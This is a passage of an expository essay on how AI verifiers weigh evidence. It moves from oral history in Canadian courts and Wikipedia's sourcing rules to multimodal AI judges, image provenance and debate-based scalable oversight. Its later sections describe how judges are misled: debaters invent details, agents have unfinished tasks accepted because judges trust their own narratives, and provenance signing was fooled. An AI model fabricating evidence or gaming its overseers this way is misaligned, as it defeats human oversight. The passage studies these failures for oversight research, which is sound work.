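| Adaawk and kungax | Admitted them but gave them no independent weight, because they mixed fact with belief, lacked detail about particular lands, and only a small group could confirm them | All oral histories have these features to some degree, so none could ever count by itself |
| Family recollections | Accepted that they proved land use for about 100 years, but found them too imprecise about earlier times | Precise evidence about so distant a time is almost impossible to get, and recollections can still help show that present occupation has older roots |
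| Sworn statements of territory, which relied heavily on the words of people now dead | Refused to admit those words, because few outsiders knew of them, the claims were in dispute, and the communities had discussed land claims for years | Oral history is often local, land claims are almost always in dispute, and communities keep their history alive by discussing it |

Under the trial judge's last objection, a community's history becomes suspect if its members discuss it shortly before a trial, but they will lose that history if they stop discussing it.

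The Supreme Court held that judges must put oral history on an "equal footing" with historical documents and assess it case by case, because otherwise people without written records would face an "impossible burden of proof". It ordered a new trial, partly because of a separate defect in how the chiefs had presented their claim. It also said the new judge might well reach some or all of the same findings. According to the Centre for First Nations Governance's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia [1997] 3 SCR 1010*, the case never went back to trial, so we don't know whether the trial judge's approach to evidence led to a false rejection.

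The adaawk did have a safeguard, since houses perform them at feasts where anyone who questions a detail can object. How much silence proves depends on who is listening. Suppose a neighbour whose own land is at stake would stay silent 90% of the time on hearing a true boundary, but only 10% of the time on hearing a false one. The neighbour's silence would have a likelihood ratio of 9. If everyone at the feast would gain from the claim, they might stay silent 95% of the time either way, and the ratio would be 1. The trial judge therefore had reason to ask whether rival groups had heard these histories. But the answer could justify only giving a particular history less weight, not a general rule that oral history counts only when it confirms something else.

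An AI verifier follows such a rule if it reads the keeper's account but accepts it only when a document already states the same fact.

### The limit in Mitchell

In 1988 Grand Chief Michael Mitchell, a Mohawk of Akwesasne, brought blankets, bibles, motor oil, a washing machine and other goods into Canada from the United States. He declared the goods at customs but said his people had a right to bring them in without paying duty. The officers told him he would owe $142.88. To establish the right in court, he had to prove that before Europeans arrived, Mohawks had carried goods north across the St. Lawrence River to trade.

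The Supreme Court of Canada's *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001) confirmed that oral history is admissible if it is useful and reasonably reliable, subject to a judge's usual power to exclude evidence that could do more harm than good. Oral history can be useful because no other record may exist. Its reliability depends on whether the witness is a reasonably good source for the history of the people concerned. Mitchell himself was a good enough source because he had studied his community's history from an early age, archaeological and historical evidence confirmed his testimony, and the trial judge believed him.

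But Mitchell had testified only that his people had always planted, fished and hunted at Akwesasne. He had not mentioned trade north of the river, and the other evidence didn't establish it. The Federal Court of Appeal had inferred such trade from a book reporting that the Iroquois, the confederacy to which the Mohawks belonged, prized copper from the Great Lakes region. But the book describes the copper arriving through peoples to the west, while the Mohawks were at war with their northern neighbours. The remaining evidence was a single stone knife, treaties that did not mention any earlier trade, and the Mohawks' part in the later fur trade. The Supreme Court rejected the claim.

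The appeal judges made the same mistake with a written source that AI judges make when they accept a page just because it is on the right topic. The Supreme Court objected to evidence "artificially strained to carry more weight than it can reasonably support", whatever its form, and did not fault the oral testimony for being oral.

We can reconcile the two decisions by thinking in likelihood ratios. *Delgamuukw* forbids judges to give all oral history a ratio of 1 (no evidential weight) because it is oral, but under *Mitchell* they also can't raise a low ratio because the claimant has nothing better. If the bridge keeper says only "I locked the gate at six", a verifier could accept this as strong evidence that the bridge was closed but weak evidence that flooding was the reason.

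Some scholars think the courts have changed less than *Delgamuukw* suggests. Napoleon (2014), in *Delgamuukw*, criticises judges for still treating oral histories as cultural artefacts, which she calls "appallingly ethnocentric". A judge can admit an adaawk and still fail to understand it as a record of who owns which land. A language model might similarly accept a kind of evidence that is rare in its training data but misunderstand what it records.

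### Wikipedia's rules on sources

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, and it has no judge to hear witnesses. Its verifiability policy, in its 2024 wording, requires editors to base everything in an article on reliable, published sources. An editor who is certain of a fact still cannot add it if nobody has published it. If somebody challenges a claim, whoever added it must supply a source, or other editors may delete the claim. Deletion does not mean the claim is false. The policy cites an email in which Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, preferred "zero information" to false information.

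Wikipedia counts a source as published if it is available to the public in some form, which includes documents in open archives and inscriptions on tombstones. Sources need not be free, in English or online. An editor could therefore cite a plaque on the Marrow Lane footbridge, or a log in a public archive that most AI verifiers could not open. But the source must be reliable, which rules out most personal websites and social media posts.

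Wikipedia's no original research policy is a second barrier. Editors may not add facts from their own experience or combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. An editor who interviewed the keeper and wrote up the answers would break this rule. Editors may transcribe a recording, though, so the policy doesn't exclude evidence just because it was spoken. If a local newspaper printed the interview, editors could use it for plain facts. Wikipedia's page on interviews still advises caution, because most of the content comes from the person interviewed and may be wrong even if the newspaper is reputable.

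Wikipedia tightened its rules after a series of hoaxes. *When Knowledge Isn't Written, Does It Still Count?* (Krishna, 2011) reprints a *New York Times* report that describes the worst of them, a 2005 article that maligned the newspaper editor John Seigenthaler for no apparent reason. Hoaxes remain the best reason to keep the rules strict, because readers cannot tell an honest editor from a hoaxer. A published source, like the link in a Community Note, lets readers check a claim without trusting whoever added it.

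### The oral citations project

The rule disadvantages some communities far more than others. Figures in the Centre for Internet and Society's *People are Knowledge* imply that Britain produced about one book for every 370 people in 2005, compared with one for every 7,900 in South Africa and one for every 11,300 in India. Many of the books in India and South Africa are in libraries without electronic indexes.

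In 2011 Achal Prabhala, an adviser to the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried using people's spoken accounts as sources for articles. Working in Malayalam, Hindi and Northern Sotho, Prabhala and local editors recorded people describing everyday things, in person or by phone, then uploaded the recordings and linked them to articles. One subject was *dabba kali*, a children's game in the Indian state of Kerala. The Malayalam Wikipedia already had a detailed article on its rules, with photographs but no sources. Another subject was *morula*, an alcoholic drink from a village in Limpopo, South Africa.

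One of the recordings, Wikimedia Commons' *PeopleAreKnowledge Kgati Interview1.ogg*, lasts about twelve and a half minutes. The speaker, Sandra Moremi, gives her name and where she comes from, and Prabhala explains that the interview is for Wikipedia. The audio contains both the Northern Sotho and a spoken English translation, so a listener who knows both languages can check the interpreter. Recording has limits, however. When Prabhala's team asked another villager, Philipine Moremi, how to make morula, she kept saying it would be better to demonstrate. She presumably remembered how to make it, but words alone were a poor way to convey what she knew.

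These subjects are also easier to check than the keeper's claim. Many people know how to play dabba kali, and *Wiki goes the oral citation way* (Chokkapan, 2012) reports that many women in Limpopo are expert brewers, so an interviewer can check one person's account with others. But the keeper may be the only person who saw the water on 3 March, so the project's results would not justify treating every recorded statement as equally good.

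The organisers expected a clash with the ban on original research, and editors did disagree. In a discussion of *Recent research* (2013), a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, one editor saw little difference between citing a person's written observations and citing their recorded spoken ones. Another asked how Wikipedia would deal with fringe ideas that had no other support. A third thought that readers could verify a recorded interview, but that editors might give one person's view too much weight, for example on a traditional cure.

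The third editor identified the main difficulty. An uploaded recording is public, so it arguably counts as published, and anyone can check what the speaker said. But nobody independent has checked whether the speaker was right or whether others in the community agree.

Since then, volunteers have made many more recordings. Editors can store and transcribe oral accounts, but Wikipedia's rules still generally require a reliable publisher to print an account before an article can rely on it. Global Voices' *How citizen archivists in South Asia confront the online marginalization of oral* (2025) reports that volunteers from 14 South Asian language communities had produced 227 recordings and were transcribing them and linking them to Wikipedia and its sister projects. A field diary from OpenSpeaks Archives (2026), a digital archive for languages with few resources, describes a year-long project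 to demonstrate how oral history in such languages could serve as a source of knowledge. A proposal on the experimental site Wikispore, *Getting to work on Oral Citations / Oral Knowledge*, lists its stage as "Brainstorming / Exploring".

### Safeguards that a program could check

Courts, feasts and archives rely on five main safeguards between them. An AI verifier could check parts of each if it had access to the right records.

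| Safeguard | Weakness it addresses | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|
| Identified speaker | The witness may be invented, in no position to perceive the event, or free to lie without consequences | Whether such a person exists and had access to the event, but not, from the name alone, whether that person made the statement |
| Recording | Whoever passes on the statement may misquote it | Whether the report matches the audio, if the audio is genuine |
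| Questioning | A first account can hide errors of perception, memory or wording | Whether the answers are consistent and specific, if the program has a transcript or can call the witness |
| Corroboration | One person may be mistaken or lying | Whether documents or measurements agree, and whether they have separate origins, if those are on record |
| Known line of transmission | An account can change as it passes from person to person | Whether each step has a name and date, but not what changed in retellings that nobody recorded |

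Archives already collect much of this information. Wikispore's *Oral knowledge* discussion page quotes sample citations from an oral-history archivist at Daugavpils University in Latvia. One gives the speaker's initials, sex and year of birth, the name of the person who recorded and transcribed the interview, the date and place, the length (45 minutes) and the language (Russian). A program could compare these details with the archive's catalogue and the audio. Citing a witness by initials also lets the archive keep the identifying details while the witness remains anonymous to readers.

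Questioning is harder to automate because it matters who answers. A program that phoned the keeper could ask how the keeper remembers the date and how much of the deck was under water. If it put the same questions to the AI system that reported the call, it would learn only whether the system could give consistent answers, which a capable system could do even if it had invented the witness.

Corroboration is the easiest safeguard for a program to check, but a verifier that requires full corroboration repeats the trial judge's mistake in *Delgamuukw*. Partial corroboration can be enough. Suppose the keeper's reported account includes the height of the river, which the verifier can compare with the river agency's gauge. If a genuine account would match the gauge 90% of the time and an invented one 30% of the time, a match has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of a genuine account. But if the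 AI system can look up the gauge before it writes, an invented account would match just as often as a genuine one, and the ratio would fall to 1. The verifier should look for details that it can check but the system could not have looked up, such as the time the gate was locked, as recorded in a private log.

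## How verifiers handle images, recordings and measurements

A verifier can use the photograph of the Marrow Lane footbridge in two ways. If its judge is a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), the judge can inspect the photograph directly. Otherwise, another system inspects the photograph and describes it to the judge. The judge then has only the description to go on, and the system that wrote it may be an AI system that is rewarded when the judge believes the description.

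Even an honest description leaves things out. On *Sci-MMR* (2026), a benchmark of questions about scientific papers, models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly when they saw the figures and 38.7% when they had only the captions. The gap is fairly small, and two models did better with captions alone. But scientists write captions to explain their figures, and a stranger's caption for a photograph of a bridge is probably less informative.

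### How accurately judges read pictures

In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) asked AI judges to choose the better answer in each of 4,000 pairs. The answers included generated images, edited images, illustrated texts and solutions to visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the human experts 76.3% of the time, GPT-5 72.2% and GPT-4o 59.7%, where guessing would give about 50%. People agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. For three of the four tasks, the researchers removed pairs that AI judges found easy, which lowers the judges' scores, and pairs on which people disagreed strongly, which raises the rate of agreement among people. A small judge trained for this kind of task later reached 77.0% (*MJ1*, 2026).

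AI judges do much better on narrow questions than on whole outputs. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched human answers to specific visual questions 94.5% of the time, and 88.1% of the time on whole cases. The *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) found that a Gemini judge agreed with people on only 66.5% of images and 74.4% of videos when deciding whether a model's whole output was correct. A verifier would therefore do better to ask "Is the gate shut?" than "Does this picture support the claim?" Most of these tests use AI-generated pictures, so they don't directly measure how well a judge handles a news photograph.

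Images can also sway a judge, as citations do. In some of the visual puzzles, only one of the two answers contained an image. GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time when the better answer had the image, but 38.9% when the worse one did. Gemini 3 Pro had a smaller gap of 17.9 percentage points.

### Whether a verdict depends on the picture

A judge can score well on such tests without using the picture much. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that supplying the image raised judges' accuracy by less than five percentage points on two benchmarks. The judges tended to favour the more informative answer, which in many pairs is also the correct one.

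*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examines a more direct test. Suppose a photograph shows a shut gate, and a text about it wrongly states that the gate is open. The tester edits the photograph to show the gate open but leaves the text unchanged. The text is now true, so the judge's verdict should change. As a control, the tester re-encodes the original photograph without altering what it shows, which should not change the verdict.

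grounding score = P(verdict changes after the edit) − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that ignores the picture scores 0. A judge that looks at the edited picture but fails to see that the gate is now open can also score 0, so you can't tell from a score of 0 whether the judge looked at the picture.

A second measurement on the unedited photograph can. The judge scores the correct text ("the gate is shut") and the false one ("the gate is open"):

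detection rate = P(the judge scores the correct text higher)

The two texts are equally plausible to anyone who can't see the picture, so a judge that ignores it should succeed at most half the time. A clearly higher rate shows that the judge uses the picture. Under the study's assumptions, the measurements also reveal how much less accurately the judge reads the edited picture than the original:

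drop in reading accuracy = detection rate − grounding score − P(verdict changes after re-encoding)

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on 242 images from four datasets. The table gives averages across the datasets for six of the judges.

| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Drop in reading accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
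| InternVL3 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |

In six of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the grounding score was below 0.20 although the detection rate was above one half. The clearest case was Llama-3.2-Vision on 22 science questions, where it preferred the correct text every time but had a grounding score of 0. An auditor who saw only that score might have discarded a judge that used the pictures. The reason for the zero is not certain. In a follow-up on the same dataset, judges' underlying scores changed without crossing the cut-off between a favourable and an unfavourable verdict, so the edits may have changed this judge's scores too.

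The missed edits are still a weakness. On the two larger datasets, the typical judge responded to only about 54% of the edits whose subject it could read in the original picture. Khanbayov and Kurban prefer the detection rate as a guide to everyday use, because overseers mostly see unedited pictures. But an image fact-checker sees many edited pictures, so both measures matter for that job. Eight of the nine judges are from an older generation, and the newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the best average on both measures.

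### When the judge also has a written account

AI systems often submit pictures with their own account of them. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, studied this with agents that operate computers. The judge read the agent's record of its reasoning and actions, looked at the last five screenshots and decided whether the agent had completed the task. People had labelled all 1,019 runs, and they marked a run as failed if the agent gave a correct answer that it had not obtained or checked on the computer.

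Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of 27 judges, at 89.7%. On 284 hard cases its accuracy fell to 69.7%, the same as a judge would score by always answering "failed". On the full set it accepted 91.1% of successful runs and 11.1% of failed ones, so its acceptance of a run had a likelihood ratio of about 8. On the hard cases those rates were 69.8% and 30.3%, which gives a ratio of 2.3. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly all of the hard cases, so its ratio on them was 1.0.

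Every judge's most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as a success. Removing the agent's written record changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing the number or choice of screenshots changed 5–7%, no more than running the same judge twice. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely on the agent's narrative more than on the screen. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they removed the whole written record but always left at least one screenshot. The written record also included useful facts, such as what the agent had typed. Still, a judge that can see an image may base its verdict mostly on the text that accompanies it.

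### A judge that cannot see the picture

In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models saw an image and argued over a question about it, and a text-only judge model chose the answer without seeing the image. The questions came from the benchmarks MME (yes/no questions about perception and reasoning), MMMU (college-level problems) and MathVista (visual mathematics). The models debated only questions on which they disagreed, and each defended its own answer. After two rounds, the judge read each debater's arguments and description of the image.

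Adhikari and Lapata compared debate with consultancy, in which one model answers the judge's questions without an opponent. The table covers only the questions on which each model disagreed with another. The last column shows the model's own accuracy, and the other two show accuracy after the judge's decision.

| Model that sees the image | After debate | After consultancy | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
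| Qwen2.5-VL | 60.5% | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 58.6% | 55.3% | 45.2% |
| Molmo-D | 58.7% | 51.7% | 37.7% |
| Molmo-O | 59.3% | 46.5% | 30.7% |

Molmo-O's large gain is partly due to its opponents, which were usually better than it was. The gain over Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest debater, is more informative, at only 5.5 points. On yes/no questions, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so random guessing would score 50%. The judge's only disadvantage was that it couldn't see the images. It was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, while each debater had about 7 billion, and it may have solved some of the college-level problems from the wording alone. The main results include no test of the judge with just the question and the two answers.

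Adhikari and Lapata trained LLaVA-1.5, an older model, on the judge's reasoning from debates. Its average accuracy on benchmarks left out of the training rose from 45.3% to 52.1%. Training it on the judge's reasoning from consultancy instead lowered its accuracy from 45.3% to 43.4%. Under consultancy, three of the four models convinced the judge more often than they were right.

The obvious danger is that a debater will invent details. The judge is instructed to rate more detailed arguments as more credible, and to check that each debater's arguments match that debater's own description. Suppose a debater invents a padlock on the Marrow Lane gate, describes it in detail and mentions it again in its argument. It would pass both checks. Its opponent can deny that the padlock exists, but the judge cannot look at the image. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model could mislead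 the judge this way, though they did not measure how often it happens. They suggest giving the judge partial access to the image. A close-up of the gate would settle the dispute. Debaters in earlier text-based experiments could similarly show the judge passages from the source.

If both debaters agree that the gate is locked, the judge has better evidence of what the photograph shows, but not of when it was taken, because both are describing the same file.

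### What provenance records and watermarks establish

A provenance record shows where a file came from and how it has changed. The main standard for signed records comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program writes statements about the file, such as when and where it was made, what edits followed and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file, and signs the record with a private key. A verifier can then check whether the file or its record has changed since signing and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

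C2PA warns that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Signing can also fail. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an entirely AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. Nikon suspended its signing service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

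Like a missing note on X, a missing record proves little, because the system is optional and people can remove the data. A verifier should not reject a photograph just because it is unsigned.

SynthID, Google's watermark, is a signal that an AI system hides in the pictures, videos and recordings it makes or edits. The signal is part of the content itself and usually survives resizing and compression. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a detected watermark means Google's AI made or edited all or part of the content. If a check finds no watermark, another company's AI could still have made the content. The Gemini app recognises only content from Google's AI, but a public detector also covers partners such as OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reports that OpenAI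 has adopted both the watermark and the C2PA standard.

An image's C2PA record and its watermark can contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, produced images with a valid C2PA record of human authorship and a watermark that marked them as AI-generated. Each check passed on its own, but checking both together classified all 3,500 test images correctly, so a verifier with access to both should compare the results.

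Neither a digital signature nor an AI watermark can establish whether an image's caption is true. A signed, unaltered photograph of a flooded bridge is still misleading if the caption names a different bridge. The caption on a watermarked photograph may still be accurate, since someone may have used AI only to brighten a genuine picture.

### Two examples of image fact-checking

A verifier can find evidence that an image is fake without reading its watermark. Caulfield's agent for checking photographs from X could not read SynthID watermarks, so it looked for other evidence. One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying a video game in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said they had known each other for about two years. It also found Xbox copies of the game on the shelf in the picture, although the Xbox edition did not come out until June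 2005. For a picture of the wrestler John Cena in a red dress, it found the original photograph, in which he wore different clothes.

Another picture showed someone fastening President Kennedy's back brace. Caulfield checked it for a watermark by hand and got a positive result, which did not show which part of the picture was AI-made. Kennedy did wear a brace, and Caulfield found an auction house's photograph of it in the same manual step. A verifier that treated the watermark as a refutation would have rejected a true claim.

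Caulfield thinks the checks are excellent but still need human validation, and gives no error rate. The method also depends on what others have published. The agent could compare the pictures with interviews, release dates and older photographs, and many of its checks reused earlier fact-checks. It would have far less published material for checking a new photograph of a small footbridge.

*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition in which systems check real claims that combine text and images, taken from fact-checking articles. Each system must find evidence, give a verdict and justify it. A verdict counts only if the evidence behind it scores above a threshold. The winner scored 0.5455 by this measure, and the remaining 45% includes both wrong verdicts and correct verdicts with weak evidence.

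The third-place system, described in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), used both direct inspection and written accounts. Its judge saw the claim's images and read text from pages found by reverse image search. Such pages can reveal that a photograph is older than its caption suggests. But the judge's instructions described the pages only as having appeared with "similar" pictures, which may show a different scene.

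Models may also have learned the answers to published claims in training. The benchmark in *VeriTaS* (2026) regularly adds new claims to reduce this problem, but *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) questions whether newer claims are enough to prevent it. They may not be, because fact-checkers had debunked some of the newly posted photographs in Caulfield's collection years before.

### Recordings and measurements

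There is much less comparable work on audio. Jin, Yuan and colleagues observe in *Omni-Reward* (2026) that most reward models offer limited support for audio and video. Chan, Zhou and colleagues, in *Omni-RewardBench*, describe existing tests as largely limited to text or to two kinds of input. Both groups built broader benchmarks, but these test whether judges share people's preferences, not whether a recording is genuine or supports a claim. There appears to be even less work on judges that assess raw sensor data.

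A verifier that can't process audio needs a transcript, which is a second-hand account of the recording. The transcript of a call with a bridge keeper might turn "the third" into "the thirteenth". It also leaves out the voice, which could help show whether the speaker was the keeper.

Measurements often reach a judge as charts, and judges misread those. When Khanbayov and Kurban had judges pick the best of several answers about charts, the share of picks that contradicted the chart ranged from 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 71% for Llama-3.2-Vision. If the river agency publishes its readings as data, a program can compare the numbers directly and avoid this problem.

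The verifier also needs to know how accurate the instrument is. Suppose the footbridge floods when the river reaches 2.0 metres, and the gauge reads 2.1. If the gauge's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and the verifier knows nothing else about the river's level, there is about an 84% chance that the river was above 2.0 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.02 metres, the river was almost certainly above that level. Neither calculation helps if the gauge is far upstream or its clock is wrong.

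### What the footbridge photograph would have to establish

A verifier might be asked to check the claim that the footbridge at Marrow Lane was closed on 3 March because of flooding. A photograph of a locked gate supports the whole claim only if four conditions hold, and the verifier can check each one separately.

| What must hold | Evidence that would help | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
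| The picture shows the Marrow Lane bridge | Landmarks that match other photographs, or a signed location | Another bridge may look the same, or the recorded location may be wrong |
| Somebody took it on 3 March | A signed date and time | The camera's clock may be wrong; finding no earlier copy online proves little |
| Nobody altered the gate, the water or any sign | A valid signature from the camera, or a matching picture from another witness | The camera may have signed a fake; a clear watermark check covers only some AI tools |
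| Flooding was the reason for the closure | Water on the deck, a sign that gives the reason, or the keeper's account | A gate locked for repairs, or every night, looks the same |

The cause is the hardest thing to establish from a picture. Suppose the first three conditions hold and the gate was locked for the day. If flooding was the reason, a photograph might show water on the deck only 60% of the time, because the water could have drained before anyone took the picture. If the reason was something else, it might show water 5% of the time. Water in the picture then has a likelihood ratio of 12 in favour of flooding, and a dry deck has a ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.95 = 0.42. A photograph of a locked gate and a dry deck could therefore be strong evidence that the bridge was closed but weak evidence against flooding. If the keeper locked the gate at six and the picture dates from noon, the keeper's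 account of water on the deck could still be accurate.

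## How debate handles evidence the judge cannot inspect

In scalable oversight, the judge often can't inspect the evidence behind a claim. The stronger system may have read ten thousand pages, watched a sensor feed that nobody saved, or done a calculation that the judge can't repeat. If the judge accepts only what it can inspect, it will reject much of what the more capable system knows, but if it takes the system's word, it will reward fabrication. Debate is meant to avoid both errors by having a second AI system expose the first one's mistakes.

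### How a debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best way to win.

In one of their examples, a debater, Alice, states how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge has no time to count them, but can add and can test whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to state the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob chooses again. After 20 rounds they disagree about one number, and the judge tests it.

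With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE, which includes problems that need very many steps but only a moderate amount of memory. A judge who checks one system's answer without an opponent can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE.

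In such a debate, the judge skips nearly all the work but still has to check the last small piece. A debate about the bridge keeper's account would narrow to what the keeper saw at six in the morning, which the judge cannot test.

### Pixels that nobody can fake

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw a digit and gave different labels, one of them false. They then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The programs could choose misleading pixels but could not change them.

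With six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from requiring the dishonest debater to commit to a false label in advance. Without that commitment, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

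The restriction on evidence also made some lies easier to defend. Debaters could reveal only pixels that contained part of the digit. In most of the successful lies, the debater claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have a line, but the rules did not allow it. A verifier that accepts only documents can similarly make some true claims hard to defend.

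In a second game, people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could say anything but could reveal only one pixel in the whole debate. If Alice falsely says a pixel is green, Bob can reveal that pixel and win. If Bob doesn't, the judge can take Alice's description as accurate. The threat of revealing one pixel can therefore give the judge reason to believe many statements without checking them. Irving and colleagues found it extremely hard to lie in this game, but they played it only informally.

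Both games depend on the revealed pixels being genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

### Verified quotes from a hidden story

Later experiments replaced the picture with a text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about long science-fiction stories. The debaters read the story, while the judge saw only the question, two possible answers, the arguments and short quotes. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge rarely helped the judge. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes, and the software highlighted exact quotes.

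In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instruct the judge to trust only quotes that a program has verified. Debaters put tags around anything they present as a quote. The program marks a tagged quote as verified if it exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. It does not check untagged text.

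Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser had to argue for an assigned answer that was wrong about half the time. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly.

| Study and debaters | Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
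| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Michael and colleagues recruited most of their human debaters from a university debate team. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, yet judges did better after debates. They suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes anything in support. A single adviser can leave out passages that hurt their case. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser.

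GPT-4's debates did not help judges in 2023, partly because it argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges could often recognize that the answers were wrong without an opponent. Khan and colleagues got better results from GPT-4 Turbo by sampling 16 versions of each argument and keeping the most persuasive one.

Khan and colleagues also compared debates in which the debaters could only argue, only quote, or do both. AI judges did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotes alone. The debaters' own words gave the wrong side a chance to mislead the judge. Some AI judges also believed unverified quotes despite being told not to, so marking a quote as unverified doesn't guarantee that the judge will ignore it.

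*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on all of them. When the judge could not see the relevant article, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did better still when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

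Much of the early success of debate therefore came from getting hidden evidence to the judge. A judge that can read the source should do so. The comparison with consultancy also somewhat favors debate, because it uses an adviser that is wrong half the time, and few real advisers are wrong that often. Kenton and colleagues addressed this by examining cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges agreed with it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In the matching debates, they were much better at noticing when the stronger model had chosen wrongly.

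### When the judge can check the work

These experiments measured verdicts but did not use them to train the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, comes closer to training because it tests whether debate helps a weaker judge produce more accurate reward labels. A stronger model solves a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model acts as critic, agreeing or disagreeing with the answer. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, then labels the answer correct or incorrect.

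The measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. Compared with hearing only the model that wrote the answer, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models. It made no significant difference for the other two. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

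The pairs that gained differed from the rest in having a critic that was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checked what the critic said. OpenAI's gpt-oss models gained nothing. Without a critic, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts. That share fell to 16–31% with a critic, because the judge tended to summarise the critic's view instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other or from general ability.

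Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, so a developer could save money by using one critique per answer. But the study did not train a model on the resulting rewards, so it doesn't show whether the better labels produce better models.

The successful judges could check a critic's claims by running through the code or comparing the answer with the puzzle. A judge can't check a claim like "the keeper never mentioned flooding" this way, and can only decide whether to believe the critic. The unsuccessful judges treated critics' claims like this even when they could have checked them.

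### Three tests of the quotation rule

The quotation rule depends on a single text that both debaters can read, that neither wrote, and that everyone accepts as the authority. The stories met these conditions. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every careful reader had agreed on. They acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story.

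Suppose the hidden text is the council's log for the Marrow Lane footbridge. It contains this entry: "The keeper locked the gate at 6.00. The keeper reopened it at 6.40."

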